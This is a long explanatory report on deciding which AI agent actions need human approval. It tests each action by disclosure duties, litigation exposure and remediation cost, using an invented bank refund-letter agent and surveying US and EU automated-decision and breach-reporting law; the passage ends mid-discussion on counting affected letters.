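# When a Wrong AI Output Should Need Human Approval: Disclosure, Litigation and Remediation as Tests

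## What the approval rule asks, and the terms it needs

An approval rule for an AI system is an organisation's policy on which of the system's actions a person must accept before they take effect. An organisation needs one when it connects a language model to its email, payment systems or customer records and lets it act there. Such software is called an AI agent. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gives sending emails, submitting filings and initiating refunds as examples of what agents can do. One way to write the rule is to suppose that an output is wrong and ask whether the organisation would have to report the error, whether it could face a lawsuit or a penalty, and what it would pay to correct the error.

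In an invented example, a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers who dispute fees, such as an overdraft charge or a late fee on a payment they believe they made on time. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the account and the fee schedule, and decides whether the bank owes a refund. If it finds that the bank owes nothing, it drafts and sends a letter refusing the refund. Most of these letters will be right, but some will be wrong because, for instance, the agent misread a date or applied last year's fee schedule. A customer who receives a wrong letter may believe it and drop the claim.

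The bank could have an employee read every letter before it goes out, but that is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of one banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, while the model's own processing made up 20 to 25 per cent. Pan does not give McKinsey's method, so the figure shows at most that oversight can cost more than the AI. Extra checking can also do harm. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects continuous human intervention to introduce more errors when software enhances photographs by fixed criteria. The bank therefore has to choose which actions a person should check.

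### Actions, approval and review

An AI action is a step by an AI system that has an effect outside it, such as sending, paying, refusing, deleting or filing. The bank's agent takes an AI action when it sends a refusal letter, but not while it drafts one, and it would also take an AI action if it closed the dispute in the bank's records without writing to anyone. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* also distinguishes an agent that may suggest a reply from one that may send it, and adds that a system fit to spot a discrepancy in an invoice may be unfit to change the supplier's payment details. Different steps can therefore need different rules, even when the same model takes them with the same error rate.

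Human approval means that a named person must accept a specific AI action before it takes effect. The action must be specific because a person can check one version of a document and the organisation can still use another. In the court case *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, the workflow included human checking, but somebody filed the uncorrected draft anyway. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* discusses the case and criticises "human review" as a risk register entry because the phrase doesn't specify what the reviewer could see, what the reviewer had to verify, or whether the approval applied to the version that the organisation used. At the bank, if the agent rewrites a paragraph after an employee has accepted the letter, the employee has not approved the letter that the customer receives.

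Approval differs from monitoring, in which a person watches the agent work and can stop it, and from review afterwards, in which a person looks at what the agent has already done. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval the letter stays in the queue, under monitoring it goes out, and under review afterwards it has already gone.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides actions into tiers along much the same line. "Autonomous" actions proceed on their own, "notify" actions proceed with the operator's knowledge, and "approve" actions wait for explicit consent. AWS also recommends a time limit on waiting, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For the refusal letter, the default would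 have to be leaving it unsent, since a letter sent when the time limit expires has had no approval.

Practitioners often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop", but they use the second phrase loosely. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at a networking company uses it for an arrangement in which an agent repairs a network at 2 a.m. and an employee reads the logs in the morning. The employee can correct a bad repair but not prevent it, so by this report's definitions the arrangement is review afterwards rather than monitoring.

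Some writers doubt that approval can work for advanced agents. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* sorts agents by complexity and consequence, and argues that the most advanced ones already act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to follow. It proposes that people oversee these agents from above the loop, using monitoring software that translates the agents' behaviour into warnings people can use. The argument is strong for agents that arrange payments with other companies' agents in milliseconds, but much weaker for the refusal letter, which is a page of text about one fee that an employee can compare with one account. Approval suits actions like this, which matter a good deal but are simple enough to check.

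For actions that do not justify approval, the usual alternative is sample review, in which a person checks a chosen share of AI actions, usually after they have taken effect. An employee might read one refusal letter in twenty. Sample review can reveal a pattern, such as a fee schedule that the agent keeps misreading, but it does not directly help a customer whose letter falls outside the sample.

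### Exposure and the three questions

Exposure is the expected cost to the organisation if a given output is wrong, with each possible cost weighted by its probability. If one wrong output in a hundred leads to a claim that costs $10,000, claims add $100 to the exposure of every wrong output. Exposure does not include the probability that the output is wrong, or losses that stay with the customer. The bank customer who believes a wrong letter and gives up loses the fee, and that loss reaches the bank only through a complaint, a claim, a regulator or the bank's own correction.

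An organisation cannot count on the company that supplies the model to bear the loss from a wrong output. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Other contracts may divide the loss differently, but a bank that signed this provider's terms would have to treat a wrong letter as its own.

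The rule estimates exposure by means of three questions about an output that is, by assumption, wrong:

1. Would the organisation have to report the error to a regulator, to investors or to the people it affected? (A legal duty to do so is a disclosure duty.)
2. Could the error lead to a lawsuit or a penalty?
3. What would it cost to put the error right? (This is remediation: finding everyone affected, correcting the error and compensating them.)

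The bank's compliance staff, lawyers and complaints department can answer these questions for refusal letters as a class before the agent sends any, and they don't need to know how the model works. Deloitte, the professional services firm, suggests that a company's legal team help decide in advance where to set approval thresholds and when a person must step in.

The answers depend on which error the bank assumes. A letter can wrongly deny a refund, give the wrong reason for the right decision, or go to the wrong address with a stranger's account details in it. An employee who considers only the denied refund may conclude that the worst outcome is a $35 correction and miss the privacy breach. The bank therefore has to list the plausible errors for each type of action before answering. It must decide separately how to combine the answers, including whether a single "yes" should be enough to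 require approval.

### Why the questions set confidence aside

One alternative is for the agent to send the letters it is sure about and pass the rest to a person. This rule leaves out how the harm from a wrong letter compares with the labour of reviewing it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) includes both in a simple model where an agent makes a yes-or-no prediction, then either acts on it or hands the case to a human. Handing over the case carries a fixed loss for the human's labour. Acting carries no loss if the prediction is right and a larger fixed loss if it is wrong.

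Suppose the agent has probability *p* of being right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error, while handing over costs the labour and nothing else. Handing over is cheaper whenever *p* falls below this threshold:

threshold = 1 − (cost of human labour ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs ten times as much as a check, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, and at a thousand times, to 99.9 per cent. A bank that knows its agent's confidence in a letter is 95 per cent therefore can't tell whether that is high enough unless it also knows how much an error would cost. The three questions help it estimate that cost.

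An agent's confidence affects how often errors happen, but not how serious each one is. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer gets the same letter and has the same grounds for complaint whether the agent was 99 per cent or 60 per cent confident.

The stated confidence may also be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 95 per cent of the cases where it reports 95 per cent confidence. *Act or Escalate?* includes a proof that expected cost rises with the size of the miscalibration. A confidence filter is weakest against errors the agent makes with full confidence, and an agent that misread a fee schedule would repeat such an error in letter after letter. The commentary on Mondaq warns that an agent can repeat a mistake before anyone detects it, and on a scale that is hard to undo.

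Confidence is still useful. A bank that approves no refusal letters in advance could focus its sample review on the ones the agent was least sure of. A rule based only on exposure would send people a great many outputs that are almost never wrong, so the bank also has to consider the error rate when it weighs approval against its cost. The model in *Act or Escalate?* makes approval look better than it is, because it counts labour as the only cost of handing over a case and so ignores reviewers who accept wrong letters. Reviewers often do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it deserves.

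### Comparison with reversibility, confidence and spending limits

Designers of AI agents already have criteria for when to stop and involve a person, and most concern the action itself. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files for a user. The developer labels each kind of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so the agent prompts the user to approve or disapprove first. Scrolling a page is labelled "never", so the agent does it without approval. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", and a second language model determines whether the user needs to approve it.

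This is human approval in the full sense, but the labels fit the refusal letter poorly. If the bank's agent sends letters by clicking a button on a web page, the click is labelled "maybe" whether the letter refuses a refund or confirms an appointment, and whether it needs approval depends entirely on the second model's judgement. The developer who wrote the label could not have known what the button would send. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in deciding when an agent should ask the user for help. They had no ground truth for when an interruption is right, and settled on their instructions by trying the system out.

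Under the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), the agent escalates to a human if its probability of success is below a confidence threshold, if the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit. Roitman counts sending emails as irreversible, along with deleting files and making purchases.

If the bank sends its letters by email, this formula requires approval for all of them, including appointment reminders. A bank that sends thousands of messages a day would soon want to take routine email off the irreversible list. That would leave the spending limit and the confidence threshold. The spending limit does not catch a wrongly refused refund, because refusing costs the bank nothing at the time. With a $100 limit, the agent would need approval to pay a $150 refund that the customer deserved, but not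 to refuse it. The confidence threshold would also miss a wrong refusal if the agent was confident in it.

Other designs come closer to the three questions because they include the size of the harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by reversibility and by impact, defined as how much damage the action does if wrong. AWS sorts its tiers by the same two properties, and Pan's list for banks consists of customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

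"Impact if wrong" already assumes an error, and the legal questions add a way to assess its impact. Two engineers asked to rate the impact of a wrong refusal letter as low, medium or high may well disagree and have no way to settle it. The law determines whether a particular error triggers a disclosure duty, though the answer is sometimes contested, and the bank can use its own records to estimate the cost of correcting a thousand wrong letters.

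The questions also correct a weakness in how engineers tend to use reversibility. The bank may still have to report a wrong refusal, or face a claim over it, after sending a second letter and paying the refund, so the refusal may be harder to undo than it looks. Nobody can unsend an appointment reminder, but one with a slightly wrong time would seldom lead to more than an apology.

Reversibility and spending limits still have one practical advantage, because software can check them at the moment of action. An organisation can use the three questions to decide in advance which types of action need approval, and then have software enforce that list.

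The three-question test draws on existing legal and risk practice. It has no single known author, and no published standard appears to set it out in this form, but similar rules exist. The commentary on Mondaq recommends "stop points" before an agent does anything that touches consumers or sensitive data, puts significant money at risk, or would be difficult to reverse. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, would always hand external communications and final decisions to a human, which would cover all the bank's refusal letters. The legal podcast Terms.Law advises named human verification for anything that goes to a customer, a court or a regulator. Leena AI, a software vendor with an interest in selling such controls, proposes a "liability gate" that holds back certain actions even when the AI's confidence is 99.9 per cent. These rules mostly sort actions by recipient or type. An organisation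 that uses the three questions has to find out what each error would lead to, which takes more work but gives it grounds for treating a refusal letter differently from an appointment reminder.

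## Listing the AI's actions and the decisions that law reserves for people

An organisation needs to list what its AI systems do before it can write approval rules, because each rule applies to particular actions. Deloitte advises legal departments to start by mapping every agent in use or in development, and reports that many departments are surprised by how many agents exist. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's guide to buying AI agents, describes a similar record for each agent. The record covers the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are prohibited. The firm suggests setting these limits separately for each workflow.

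The list also shows which decisions the law already requires a person to make, regardless of the organisation's estimated exposure.

### Breaking a workflow into actions

Suppose that the bank from the earlier example receives 500 customer messages a day through its app, and that 400 of them dispute a fee. The agent grants 150 refunds and refuses 250. The bank could list the steps as follows (all the figures are invented):

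| Step | What the agent does | Who is affected | Times a day | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Sorts the message by type | Customer | 500 | The disputes team, which sees only what the agent passes on |
| Read | Looks up the account and fee schedule | Customer | 400 | The agent, in its next step |
| Recommend | Concludes that the bank does or doesn't owe a refund | Customer | 400 | The agent, or an employee if one decides |
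| Draft | Writes the letter | Nobody yet | 400 | Any employee who edits it |
| Send | Sends a refusal | Customer | 250 | The customer, who may drop the claim |
| Commit | Promises a refund by a certain date | Customer, bank | 150 | The customer, who may spend the money early |
| Pay | Credits the account | Customer, bank | 150 | The customer and the bank's accountants |
| File | Records the dispute as closed | Customer | 400 | The employee who answers the next complaint |
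| Delete | Removes documents the customer uploaded | Customer | 400 | Anyone who reopens the dispute |

Reading and drafting belong on the list even though they are not AI actions. An error that reaches the customer in a letter often begins when the agent reads the account, and a change of settings can allow an agent that only drafts letters to send them.

The last column helps find errors that nobody would complain about. If the agent wrongly records a dispute as closed, the customer receives nothing and has nothing to object to. But an employee who answers the same customer a month later may see "closed" and repeat the refusal. A promise can also do harm before any money moves, for instance if the customer writes a cheque expecting a refund that never arrives.

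Deletion is easy to leave off the list because it looks routine. Under Colorado's new law on automated decisions, discussed below, an organisation must keep, for at least three years after a covered decision, the records it needs to show compliance. An agent that deletes files after each case could destroy those records.

### Incoming messages that start a legal process

Most of these steps go wrong when the agent produces something false, but the first can go wrong even if everything the agent writes is true. A legal article on Mondaq about chatbots gives four examples of messages that may have legal effect: "I dispute this transaction", "That transfer was not mine", "I revoke authorization" and "I need an accommodation". A chatbot may answer any of them politely and accurately but fail to pass it to the people who handle disputes, fraud, payments or accommodations, and measuring the chatbot's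 factual accuracy would not detect that failure.

The consequences of a disputed transaction in the United States depend on the type of account. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, such as debit card payments. It requires a bank to follow a set procedure once it receives oral or written notice of an error. The notice must identify the customer and the account and indicate why the customer believes there is an error. The bank may require written confirmation within 10 business days of an oral notice, but the procedure starts with the oral notice. The bank then normally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account.

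A customer who types "I dispute this transaction" into the bank's app may therefore have started the bank's investigation period. The customer has logged in, so the bank knows who is writing and from which account. Whether the message counts as notice still depends on what else it contains, on the channel, and on what the bank has told customers about reporting errors. If it does, an agent that leaves it in a chat log for a week has used half of the ordinary investigation period.

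Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit, has a stricter procedure for billing errors on credit cards. The customer's notice must generally be in writing, go to the address the creditor has designated for such notices, and arrive within 60 days after the creditor sent the first statement containing the error. The same sentence typed into a chat window may therefore have no formal effect. This could happen to a customer who disputes a late fee because the payment arrived on time, since failing to credit a payment properly counts as a billing error under the regulation.

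This makes the agent's reply more dangerous under Regulation Z. If the agent says it has "opened a dispute", the customer has no reason to write to the designated address and may let the 60 days pass. The article on Mondaq leaves open what the creditor would then owe. Under Regulation E, the main danger is that the agent fails to pass on a message that already counted as notice.

In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, published a paper that listed failure to recognise disputes among the recurring risks of banking chatbots. The paper expressly created no new duties, but the failures it describes are useful test cases.

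Human approval is a poor remedy for missed messages, because a message the agent overlooks is never submitted for approval. The bank can instead have software send anything that might be a dispute to the disputes team, even if this causes many false alarms. It can also have an employee check a sample of the messages the agent treated as ordinary conversation. For credit cards, it can use a reply with preset wording, so that the customer always gets the correct address and deadline.

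### Decisions that a person must make

General laws on automated decisions make four kinds of demand. Some require a person to make the decision. Others allow the affected person to ask for human review, require the organisation to give notice or reasons, or require someone to supervise the system. Only a requirement that a person decide amounts to human approval, and it is the rarest of the four. (Banks and health insurers have further rules of their own.)

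One of the clearest examples is a California statute enacted in September 2026, which applies to employers from 1 July 2027. Under the text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy's page, *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work product or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

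The statute is narrower than a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors. The new statute doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over the word. An employer has good reason not to rely heavily on a favourable reading, because once a complainant shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. The simplest course is to require a documented human decision whenever a score plays a part in discipline or dismissal.

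The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a wider rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an organisation should confirm the text in force before relying on these details.

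In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the phrase "based solely", which is that an organisation could have an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

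The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. On SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have had no duties under Article 22 because it did not decide, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen, which would have left a gap in the applicant's protection. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

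The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not directly settle what happens when a bank employee accepts a recommendation from the bank's own AI agent. But under the ruling's reasoning, a nominal approver is still hard to defend. If employees accept 249 of every 250 recommended refusals without opening the account, the agent's recommendation determines the outcome about as firmly as SCHUFA's score did.

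It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the refusal of a small fee refund. The sum will seldom affect anyone significantly, but a customer with a contractual right to the refund could argue that the refusal has legal effects. An EU bank's lawyers would have to decide this before the bank could apply the three questions to the letter.

### What counts as a person deciding

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions contain the most precise definition of human involvement among these laws. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the provisions on automated decisions. The regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids that description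 if its reviewer does three things:

- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision;
- analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

If a reviewer meets this standard, the regulations on automated decisions do not apply to the system. They would apply to the bank mainly in its role as an employer, because the privacy statute behind them exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

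The same reviewer may make no difference in Colorado. The state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes its main duties when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. A system does so if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

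ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, contrasts the Colorado act with California's approach because the act has no general exclusion for decisions that a person has reviewed. A company might still argue that a reviewer who checked every case independently had removed the system's influence, but Colorado's draft rules would make that argument harder. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft of 6 October 2026 presumes material influence whenever the decision-maker sees the system's score or recommendation and the decision matches it. If a manager saw candidates' promotion scores and made a decision that matched them, the presumption would apply even if the manager had also interviewed everyone and read their files.

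The company can rebut the presumption, but the draft isn't final. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a hearing on 26 October at which some speakers wanted the test to depend on whether the person had actually relied on the system. Their objection has some force, since a careful reviewer will often agree with a system that is usually right. But a regulator who looks only at the result can't tell that reviewer from one who agreed without reading.

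The design of the approval screen also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by how much the person can change the machine's output. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the process. In "endpoint action", the machine hands over once, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction", the person and the machine pass the work back and forth. For example, a driver who can only take or ignore a route planner's single suggestion is a trivial monitor, while one who chooses among several routes performs an endpoint action.

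By this classification, an employee who can only send or block a letter is a trivial monitor, even though no letter goes out without that employee's consent. This power may be enough to stop a bad letter, but it would not meet California's standard, which requires the reviewer to be able to change the decision. If the bank needs its approval step to count legally, the employee must also be able to grant the refund.

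### Review when the affected person asks

Several laws allow an automated decision to stand unless the affected person objects. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. California's privacy regulations generally let people opt out of automated decision-making, but a business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

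Under Colorado's act, a person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Adverse outcomes include denying or ending a service and, in some cases, offering much worse terms than similar customers receive. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must not default to the system's output. If an agent closed a bank account, the reviewer would need to look at the transactions themselves as well as the agent's summary.

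This requires trained staff, retained evidence and a decision that the organisation can still reverse, but it does not require approval in advance. The October draft would also have the organisation pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrects inaccurate data. A bank whose agent closes accounts would therefore need a way to suspend a closure.

A right to ask for review helps only people who use it. A customer who believes a wrong letter will not ask for review, but human approval before the letter is sent could protect that customer too. An organisation that provides review on request has met a legal duty, though it may still have a good reason to check the same action earlier.

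### Notice and reasons

Colorado's act requires notice at two points. Before using a covered system, the organisation must clearly tell consumers that it will, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to get further information, correct personal data and ask for review.

The first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives examples from banking. "Bank ABC closed your checking account" would adequately describe a decision. The organisation would also have to give the principal reasons, and citing its "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. In another example, a bank's software sends a credit card debt to collections after inferring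 that the customer is unlikely to pay. The bank would have to disclose the inference and the customer's location, credit score and payment history, on which it was based.

Under that draft, an organisation that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision does not comply. An agent that makes the right decision but gives the wrong reason could therefore put the bank in breach, so for covered decisions the bank has to treat the explanation as a separate output that can be wrong.

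California's statute on dismissals requires an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to give the employee a separate written notice when it tells them of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so an employer that skipped the review could not truthfully send it. California's privacy regulations generally require a business to give notice before it uses a covered system, and allow people to ask afterwards how the system reached its output.

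A duty to give notice adds an item to the inventory, because the notice is another document the agent may draft and send. The duty does not by itself require anyone to approve the decision or read the notice.

### Supervision of the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

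For nearly all high-risk systems, this leaves open whether a person approves each output, watches the system run or reviews results afterwards. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Two people must generally confirm such a match before anyone acts on it.

Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. An agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan would be high-risk, but one that only resolves fee disputes probably would not.

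Chiodo and colleagues criticise both Article 14 and Article 22 for taking too little account of the different ways humans can be involved. The criticism is fair for the approval rule, because an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still not know which outputs a person should see before they take effect.

### The sorted list

The bank can now add the legal position to its inventory. The table includes actions beyond fee disputes because a bank that uses one agent will probably use others.

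| Action | What the law requires | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an employee in California mainly because of a software score | A person must corroborate the decision (from 1 July 2027) | Nothing: approval is mandatory |
| Refusing a loan to an EU applicant by software alone | A person must decide, unless an exception applies | If an exception applies, whether to require approval as well as review on request |
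| Closing a checking account in Colorado on an agent's recommendation | Notice, an explanation within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, review on request (from 1 January 2027) | Whether a person should approve the closure first |
| Scoring loan applicants in the EU | Supervision by competent people (from 2 December 2027) | Which scores, if any, need individual approval |
| Receiving a customer's report of an unauthorised debit payment in the US | Investigation, if the message qualifies as notice | How to make sure that the message reaches the disputes team |
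| Refusing a fee refund in the US | No general duty of human approval | Whether a person should approve the letter |
| Sending an appointment reminder | No general duty of human approval | Whether any check is worth its cost |

The refusal letter is probably outside the Colorado act, which excludes low-stakes, routine decisions and gives customer service triage and the "communication of decisions" as examples. But the exclusion doesn't cover decisions that materially influence the pricing of a financial service or access to one, and a customer could argue that a fee is part of an account's price. The inventory should also list deciding and sending separately, because the act treats them differently. If an agent both decides to close an account and writes to the customer, the duties apply to the closure, and the bank can't avoid them by calling the agent a letter-writing tool.

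The entries need dates, because several will change. Colorado's rules were still in draft after the October hearing, and Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that enforcement of the act depends on a pending lawsuit involving the AI company xAI. Deloitte suggests reviewing an agent's governance every quarter or at major milestones. Those reviews would also be a sensible time to check the legal column.

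Of the seven actions in the table, only the dismissal is entirely settled. The loan refusal is also settled if no exception applies. The report of an unauthorised payment needs reliable routing, not approval. The three questions apply to the other actions, including the account closure and the loan scores, for which the law sets a minimum but doesn't require a person to approve each one.

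## Would the error have to be reported?

Few laws require an organisation to report that an AI system gave a wrong answer. Most disclosure duties arise from an event, such as a data breach, misstated accounts or an injury, whether software or a person caused it. An organisation therefore has to work out whether the wrong output could lead to an event that the law requires it to report.

### From a wrong output to a reportable event

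If the bank's letter wrongly refuses a $35 refund, the bank would normally have nothing to report, because the error exposes no private information and changes its accounts by a trivial amount. A refusal letter sent to the wrong address gives a stranger the customer's name, account number and recent payments. Under the GDPR, that is a personal data breach, and a bank subject to the regulation would have to notify the data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

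An error can also cause harm indirectly. Suppose an agent credits refunds to customers but records them under the wrong heading in the ledger. This harms nobody at first, but the figures go into the quarterly accounts, and if the error is large enough, investors will have relied on false numbers.

For each plausible error, the bank's compliance staff can write down which event it could cause, which law covers that event, who has to report it and when the time limit starts. The company that made the error is not always the one that reports to the regulator. Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles data for a bank tells the bank, and the bank notifies the authority. Under the EU AI Act, the company that developed the system has the main duty to report, but an organisation that uses the system must inform the developer and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

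A few reporting duties apply even if nobody is harmed. Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. If software that counts as a medical device recommends a lethal dose and a nurse rejects it, human approval has prevented the injury, but the manufacturer may still have to report the malfunction.

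### The main duties and their deadlines

The table covers the duties that organisations using AI in finance and health care are most likely to face. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US listed companies, which announce major events on Form 8-K. HIPAA is the US health privacy law, FINRA oversees US brokerage firms, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices.

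| Duty | Event that triggers it | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| GDPR Article 34 | A personal data breach likely to create a high risk for people | The people affected | Without undue delay |
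| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company determines is material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that determination |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 4.02 | A conclusion that investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts because of an error | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that conclusion |
| HIPAA breach notice | A breach of unsecured health information | The people affected and the US health department, plus the media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery; if fewer than 500 people are affected, the department may receive its notice up to 60 days after the end of the year |
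| US banking agencies' incident rule | A computer-security incident that has materially disrupted banking services, a major business line or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to | The bank's main federal regulator | As soon as possible and within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred |
| FINRA Rule 4530 | Listed events, such as certain customer complaints, and the firm's own conclusion that it has broken the rules in a widespread or systemic way | FINRA | Promptly and within 30 days of when the firm knew, or should have known or concluded |
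| FDA device reports | A death or serious injury to which a device may have contributed; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | Manufacturers report to the FDA; hospitals report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and injuries to the manufacturer | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days for the most urgent dangers; 10 working days for hospitals |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

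The time limits start at different points. The 72 hours under the GDPR run from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. The four business days under Item 1.05 run from when the company decides that the incident is material, although it must decide without unreasonable delay. A listed European bank that spent a week assessing a breach might therefore miss the deadline for notifying its data protection authority but still have time to tell its investors.

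In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, so an organisation should check which version is in force.

The AI Act's reporting duty, Article 73, kept its starting date of 2 August 2026 when the high-risk duties, which are in a different chapter, were postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems in the listed areas of use as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that Article 73 is formally in force but has little to apply to until then. A developer whose system causes a death would be unwise to rely on that reading, and other laws may require a report anyway.

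### When the answer depends on volume or materiality

Some reporting duties apply to a single error, while others apply only above a threshold. If a US health insurer's AI agent sends one patient's records to the wrong person, the insurer must generally tell the patient, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The insurer must notify the federal health department within 60 days if a breach affects 500 people or more, but it can report smaller breaches annually.

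FINRA's guidance on Rule 4530 has a looser threshold. A brokerage firm must report rule violations it finds in its own conduct if they have a widespread impact, or if they arise from a material failure of its systems and involve numerous customers, multiple errors or significant sums. One wrong letter from a brokerage's agent would rarely qualify, but 10,000 letters with the same fault could if the fault broke a financial law or rule.

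For reports to investors, the test is whether the error is material. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accountants often begin by asking whether a misstatement exceeds 5 per cent of the relevant figure. The SEC's staff accept this as a first step, but warn that a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of regulation. Companies must consider their errors both individually and together.

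The bank's agent sends 250 refusals a day. If a misread fee schedule makes one in five of them wrong, the agent sends 50 wrong letters a day, or 10,000 in 200 days. At $35 each, the bank has kept $350,000 that it owed customers. That is 0.7 per cent of profit for a bank that earns $50 million a year before tax, but 7 per cent for one that earns $5 million. The smaller bank would have to consider whether its published accounts were materially wrong, which could lead to a filing under Item 4.02. The larger bank probably would not, but both would still have to address the money they owed.

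The bank should therefore answer the question twice, once for a single error and once for the number of errors the agent could make before anyone noticed:

letters affected = letters per day × share that are wrong × days until someone notices

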